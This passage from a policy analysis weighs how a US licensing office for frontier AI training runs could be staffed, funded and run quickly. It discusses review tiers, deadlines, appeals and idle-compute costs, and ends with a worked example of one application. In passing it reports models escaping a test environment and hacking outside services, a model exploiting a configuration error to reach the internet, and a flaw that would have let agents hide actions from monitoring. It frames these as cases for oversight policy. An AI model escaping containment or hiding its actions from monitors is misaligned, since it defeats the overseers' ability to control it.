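Past employment can also become a political problem. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director of the US center, and Transformer reports that hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. His removal may discourage candidates from other AI companies.

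Temporary funding can help an office hire quickly. GAO found that BIS used emergency funds for Ukraine in 2022 to create 57 temporary positions, then moved 56 of those employees into vacant permanent posts. But the number of permanent posts stayed the same, and by the end of fiscal 2024 about 9% of BIS's posts were vacant. The same vacancy rate would leave the 60-person office short five or six reviewers.

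### Fees and outside auditors

Congress could make developers pay for the office. An hourly charge like the NRC's would match the bill to the work. At $320 an hour, 4,000 hours would cost about $1.3 million. A flat fee of $2 million would cover the smaller office's full costs. Developers spending $140 million on a run could afford either, and might prefer a fee to a long wait.

Relying on fees would be risky because so few companies would pay them. If applications fell from 15 to 8, an office funded by a flat fee per application would lose almost half its income but keep most of its costs. Annual charges on large developers, which are how the FDA already raises most of its drug-fee income, would be steadier. But if two companies provided half the budget, officials might hesitate to refuse them licenses. Congress could reduce that pressure by setting the fees in law and guaranteeing a basic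 budget from taxes.

Private auditors could do some of the work. The Great American AI Act, a draft House bill described by Transformer, would have the US center license organizations to audit AI models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. A training license could go further and require an auditor's report with each application.

If auditors did 2,500 of the 4,000 hours and officials spent 500 hours checking their work, officials would need 2,000 hours per application, which would cut the minimum staff for 15 applications from 40 to 20. However, the total work per application would rise to 4,500 hours, and the auditors would have to come from the same small group of experts, though private firms can pay them more than the government can. Lawfare describes independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even scarcer than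 the EU's supervisory staff.

Auditors also have an incentive to please the developers who choose and pay them. Boeing employees acting for the FAA had a similar conflict of interest, and a congressional investigation of the 737 MAX found that they had failed to pass on important safety concerns. To reduce this incentive, officials could choose the auditor for each application or repeat part of the auditor's work without warning.

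Part-time advisers are a cheaper source of expertise. The European Commission has appointed a panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). Part-time experts can advise on difficult technical questions, but they can't inspect data centers or handle routine applications.

### How long it would take to open

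Even modest legislation on AI has moved slowly. In 2024, a Senate committee approved a version of the bill to make the US center permanent, but senators had to introduce it again in February 2026. Obernolte announced a House bill in January, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The House science committee unanimously approved a version in June. Both bills deal with an office that already exists and has no power over developers. A licensing law would face much stronger opposition, so passing one within two years would be a good result unless there were a crisis.

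The agency would then have to write detailed rules. Agencies normally publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them before issuing a final rule. GAO studied 16 significant federal rules in 2009 and found they had taken about four years on average. Congress could set a deadline or let the agency issue interim rules that take effect before the public comments, as BIS's new controls on advanced chips did. Interim rules save time, but a hurried definition of a training run would create years of disputes.

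Recruitment can overlap with rulemaking if Congress provides the money at the start. An ordinary federal hire takes about three months, and a security clearance may add six months or more. The first reviewers would then need training, probably on practice applications.

| Step | Fast case | Ordinary case |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes a law | 6 months | 24 months |
| Agency writes the rules | 6 months, using interim rules | 24 months |
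| Agency recruits, clears and trains its first reviewers | 12 months, alongside the rules | 18 months, alongside the rules |
| Total | 18 months | 48 months |

The office's estimated opening date is mid-2028 in the fast case and early 2031 in the ordinary one, assuming a bill starts in January 2027. The date depends mainly on recruitment in the fast case and on rulemaking in the ordinary one. The unsigned memo from 2023 allowed about two years for full implementation, which is realistic if Congress has already passed the law and provided the money. A lawsuit could add a year or more in either case.

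The EU took more than five years to get from proposing the AI Act to being able to fine developers of general-purpose models under it. The Commission proposed the act in April 2021, it became law in August 2024, and the Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026.

Congress would also have to plan for the caseload when the office opens rather than when it writes the law. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the number of new American base models rises from about 40 in 2027 to about 62 in each of the next two years. At 4,000 hours per model, that increase alone would require about 59 more reviewers, almost as many people as the entire 60-person office.

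## Procedures that would shorten the wait

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each and sit idle while officials review an application, the developer loses $4.8 million a day. Over 62 days, the average time BIS took on an export application in 2025, the loss would be about $298 million.

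### What a delay really costs

The assumed $2 price is now on the low side. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year rental contracts for the H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that the transaction price was $2.74 by mid-October 2026. At that price, 62 idle days would cost $408 million.

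Newer chips cost more to rent. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that Nvidia's B200 rented for $6.75 an hour in September. At that price, 100,000 of them would cost about $1 billion over the same period. But a B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so a developer would need fewer of them for the same run.

Few developers would leave the chips idle, however, because they could use them for experiments, generating data or serving customers. If that other work were worth 70% as much as the planned run, the loss over 62 days would fall from $298 million to $89 million. The review can also overlap with planning and construction. A developer that applied 45 days before its cluster was ready would then wait only 17 days, losing $82 million if the chips were idle and about $24 million if they did the other work.

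The cost could also be much higher than the rental price, because a late model may earn less. A delay that affects every American developer equally would not change their relative positions, but foreign developers would not have to wait. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, which means the typical frontier run gets about 31% larger every 62 days. A developer held up for that long could release a model that is already somewhat behind. Nobody can reliably estimate this cost, which would matter most to companies in a close race.

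### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the best evidence of how a hold of several weeks affects a developer. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no dollar figure.

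OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until August 28, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. That pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

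OpenAI acknowledged delaying parts of Astra's development and release, but still began releasing the model on September 3. The largest run on hold was for later versions. Smaller training runs continued, and the company checked its suspended projects one by one, giving priority to safety research. A large developer can evidently survive a hold of a few weeks, at least when the hold covers only part of its work.

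OpenAI imposed these pauses itself, which made them easier to bear than a wait for a license. It chose which runs to stop, knew what it had to fix and decided when to restart. A company waiting for officials may not know whether the answer will come next week or in three months, so it cannot easily assign its chips and researchers to something else. OpenAI also spent the time repairing its security, which it would have had to do anyway.

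### Consultation before filing

In the *Certified Safe* scheme, developers consult the agency informally while they are still choosing a design. They discuss which features will be hard to show are safe, start developing tests for them and negotiate a timetable. When the application arrives, the officials already know the project, and the developer knows what evidence they want. This should prevent many of the questions that stop the clock on export applications.

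The main risk of advising companies on their plans is that officials will find it hard to refuse a plan they helped shape. A company could also receive private advice that its competitors never hear. The office could reduce both problems by having different people make the final decision, keeping a written note of each meeting, and publishing any advice that applies generally.

Consultation before filing can also hide delays. If the office expected four months of meetings before it would accept an application, its official processing time would leave out those months. It should therefore publish the time to decision from the first meeting as well as from filing.

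### Licensing the developer and reviewing only unusual runs

Much of a review covers things that change little between runs, such as data center security and staff competence. The office could examine these once, issue a developer license, and require separate approval only for unusual runs.

BIS's advance approval of foreign buyers, the validated end-user program, is a precedent. In October 2024, BIS opened the program to data centers. Three months later the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) expanded it and added several license exceptions. The rule would have required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, so it needed ways to keep ordinary sales from overwhelming BIS:

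- **Small quantities.** Most foreign buyers could receive chips with a combined performance equal to about 1,700 H100s each year without a license.
- **Trusted countries.** Companies based in the United States or 18 close partners could receive chips in those places after signing one certificate. Later shipments needed only a written notice.
- **Universal authorization.** A company from the same group could win approval to build data centers in many countries. It had to follow published security guidelines, and BIS could not add further conditions.
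- **National authorization.** Companies from most other countries needed approval for each country in which they wanted to operate, and BIS could add conditions.

The universal authorization replaced repeated reviews with standing limits. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that a holder could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and its partners, and no more than 7% in any one country there. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. The holder had to notify BIS 180 days before any chips went to a data center in a new location. If BIS refused the authorization, the company could still apply for ordinary licenses.

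National authorizations would have required much more work. The criteria covered more than two pages of the Federal Register, and other departments would have reviewed each application. BIS set the quantity limits so that the resulting clusters would be about 12 months behind the size needed for the most advanced models.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule before most of it took effect, so nobody knows whether BIS would have kept up with the applications. But the rule's structure would suit training licenses well. A developer license could cover runs up to a fifth the size of the largest, which is about a year behind the frontier if runs grow fivefold annually. The developer would need separate approval for any larger run, or for a smaller one that used an unusual method. Axios reported that Astra was the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising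 the training, and a change like that should require separate review at any size.

A developer license saves the most time of any of these procedures, but a mistake in issuing one affects every run it covers. In a pilot review at OpenAI in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this. If an office had licensed OpenAI because of its monitoring, it would have needed repeated inspections to find such a flaw. Officials might also hesitate to revoke a developer license, because doing so would stop many projects at once.

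### Review tiers

A developer license works best with several levels of review. The limits and hours in this table are assumptions for illustration.

| Tier | Runs it covers | What the office does | Time limit | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Trials, repeats and modest post-training under a developer license | Checks that the run belongs in this tier | 10 days | 100 |
| Short review | Larger runs that use familiar methods | Examines the forecast and testing schedule | 20 days | 600 |
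| Full review | Runs near the frontier, new methods, or developers with recent violations | Examines the whole plan and consults other departments | 50 days | 2,000 |

The staff savings could be large. The earlier estimate of 88 American applications in 2027 consists of roughly 18 base models, 37 large post-training runs and 33 experiments. If all the experiments and 25 of the post-training runs need only notice, while 20 runs get a short review and 10 a full one, the reviews would take 37,800 hours. If the office also spends 4,000 hours a year inspecting each of ten licensed developers, the total is 77,800 hours, or about 52 reviewers before adding any spare capacity. Reviewing all 88 runs at 4,000 hours each would take 235 reviewers.

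Developers would have a strong incentive to describe a new method as a familiar one, because the lower tiers are much faster. The office would need to move misdescribed runs to a higher tier within the first few days, and to audit some of the runs it had let through on notice alone. The AI Diffusion Rule provides an example of what a notice can contain. At least 25 days before shipping certain less powerful chips to China, an exporter had to report the chips' performance, provide a data sheet, and state whether the chips were going into a computing cluster and, if so, how powerful it would be.

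### Approving a range and allowing quick amendments

*Certified Safe* would require a developer to state the exact number of operations it planned to use. This would make the run easy to check, but developers often change their plans when early results come in. A license could instead cover a range of computation and a list of methods. For example, it might allow between 2 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP, using any of the reinforcement-learning methods listed in the application.

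If a license covered a range of training compute, the developer would have fewer reasons to return to the licensing office. The office could discourage inflated requests by basing its conditions on the top of the range. A developer that wanted permission for up to 4 × 10^26 FLOP would have to pay for security and testing suited to a model trained with that much compute, even if it stopped at half that amount.

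Some changes would still fall outside the license, so the office should sort amendments by risk as well. A developer could switch to an equally secure data center by sending a notice. The office might have five working days to decide on a new training method, but giving the model access to the live internet during training would require another full review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) already recommends training frontier models without such access.

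Small amendments can add up. If the office let each amendment increase computation by 10% over the latest total, five amendments would raise the limit by 61%. Measuring every increase against the original license would prevent this.

### Staged approval and emergency suspension

The office could also approve a run in stages, so that the developer could start while officials were still deciding what to require later. OpenAI already does something similar internally, requiring a model to pass one safety review before it moves from sandboxed research to use by employees and another before release to customers. A training license could use the same evidence at the same points, so the developer would not have to prepare it twice.

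However, each extra stage could add delay. If 18 base models a year each needed approval at three stages, the office would make 54 decisions a year, each while an expensive cluster was running. Most checkpoints should therefore require only a report, unless the results exceed limits set in the license. Officials might also find it harder to stop a run as spending grows. After 60 days on the cluster of 100,000 chips, the developer would have spent $288 million on computing.

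Quicker approval is safer if officials can suspend a run, because they can then correct a mistaken approval. The developer should be able to stop the run even faster. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A license could require a similar rule and a report to the office within a day.

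The office's suspension orders need tight limits. The law could list the permitted reasons, such as stolen weights or a model that has escaped its test environment, and end each order after 72 hours unless a senior official renewed it in writing. Otherwise an emergency order could turn into a slow review. Suspending a training run of this size for 18 days, as long as the restriction on Anthropic's models lasted, would cost $86 million in idle computing.

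### When the office misses its deadline

A time limit has little force if nothing happens when it passes. The AI Diffusion Rule called for decisions on complete applications for universal authorization within 30 days "as appropriate", which would have given applicants little basis for objecting to a late decision. A law on training licenses could instead specify that, if the deadline passes, the run is automatically approved, automatically refused or referred to more senior officials.

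**Automatic approval** at a deadline puts the pressure on the agency. A busy office would concentrate on whichever application was closest to its deadline, even if another was more dangerous. It might also refuse applications as a precaution or reject them as incomplete to gain time. Applicants would have a reason to file long applications and answer questions slowly. The US drug law of 1938 worked roughly this way. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA had only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug. When a company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to birth defects. Kelsey was right to wait, but she could do so only by working around the deadline. Congress extended it to 180 days in 1962.

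**Automatic denial** would put pressure on the applicant to file early and answer questions quickly. But an overworked or nervous official could refuse a run by doing nothing, without giving a reason. The applicant would at least get a final decision that it could challenge. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, for example, a person with a claim against the government can treat six months of silence as a refusal and go to court.

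**Referring late cases upward** gives reviewers a reason to finish on time, since few would want to explain a delay to their superiors. It also lets reviewers hand their superiors decisions they would rather avoid, which an applicant with connections to senior officials might prefer. BIS's procedure relies on referral but has no effective remedy when a case stalls near the top.

The best response to a missed deadline depends on the tier. Automatic approval makes sense for runs that need only notice, since the office has already licensed the developer and can still suspend the run. Short and full reviews should go to a small panel of senior officials, who would have seven days to decide. If the panel also missed its deadline, the developer could keep waiting or treat the silence as a refusal and appeal. About 30 such reviews a year would probably not overload the panel.

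Any of these rules also needs a limit on how often the office can stop the clock. The office could send all its questions in one batch and follow up once on the answers. After that, it would have to decide using the evidence it had.

### Trade secrets, reasons and appeals

An application for a training license would contain the model's design, its data sources and the results of trial runs. A competitor could learn far more from this file than from a typical export application, and a foreign intelligence service would want it too. If developers expected leaks, they would disclose as little as possible, and the office would have to ask more questions.

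*Certified Safe* would let applicants mark the information they consider proprietary. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization, and exempts confidential business information from public records requests. The office could also read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and record who opened each file. Outside experts with ties to a competitor should not see that material. These precautions would slow the review somewhat. Officials in other departments would need the same access, or the office would repeat BIS's problem of reviewers working from different information.

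The office should give written reasons for every refusal and every unusual condition, and publish a version with confidential details removed. Other developers could then see what evidence had succeeded, which would make later applications easier to prepare and decide. With so few applicants, readers might often guess which company a decision concerned, so the office would have to withhold some details until the model was public.

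A developer that is refused a license should be able to appeal first to officials who did not work on the case, with a decision due in about 20 days, and then to a court. Export licensing is a poor model here, because the 2018 export-control law exempts BIS's decisions from the usual judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A law on training licenses could keep that review and let judges examine secret evidence in private. Courts usually defer to the government on national security and may take months, so few developers would win in time to stay on schedule. Court review would still be useful, because officials are more likely to write careful reasons if they expect a judge to read them.

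### Limits on political intervention

Elected leaders should decide how much risk the country accepts, but they can do that through published rules. If they also intervene in individual cases, a deadline for the reviewers does not help much because, as the delays at BIS suggest, an application's longest wait can come after the reviewers finish.

The law could name the official who makes each decision and give anyone above that person three days to reverse it, in writing and with reasons. If no one did, the license would take effect. This would extend the rule that BIS already applies to other departments, whose silence counts as no objection. The office could also record every contact from the White House, Congress or a competing company about a pending application, and give that record to the courts and congressional committees.

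A president determined to influence a decision could still pressure the officials privately or replace them. Protections against dismissal might not survive a legal challenge, since recent presidents have claimed broad power to remove agency heads. These rules would mainly make intervention more visible and prevent senior officials from blocking a license by not acting on it.

### One application from start to finish

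Suppose a company with a developer license is preparing a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, which will be ready on day 90. It plans to use 3 × 10^26 FLOP for pre-training and 6 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The run would be among the largest so far, so it needs a full review. Because the developer license already covers security, the review takes 2,000 hours, and a team of ten could complete it in about 49 days.

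| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer meets the office, which explains what tests it will want |
| 25 | The developer applies for a range of 2 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 30 | The office accepts the application as complete, and the 50-day limit begins |
| 48 | The Department of Energy asks how the developer will isolate the model; the clock stops for six days |
| 86 | The limit passes with the Department of Defense still opposed, because it thinks the tests could miss hacking abilities; the case goes to the senior panel |
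| 93 | The panel approves the run on condition that the developer adds a weekly hacking test; training starts |
| 122 | At 10^26 FLOP, the scores are within the forecast, and the developer reports them without stopping |
| 151 | At 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the scores are higher than forecast but the precautions are still adequate; training continues while the developer revises its forecast |
| 180 | Pre-training ends; the developer notifies the office that it will use 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, which keeps the total within the range |
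| 190 | The model reaches a network outside its test environment, and the office suspends the run |
| 192 | The developer fixes a configuration error, inspectors confirm the repair, and training resumes |
| 203 | The run ends |

The decision came 68 days after the developer applied, slower than BIS's average in 2025. But the cluster stood idle for only three of those days, which cost $14.4 million, and the emergency suspension added another $9.6 million. If the developer had applied on the day the cluster was ready, the same review would have cost about $326 million.
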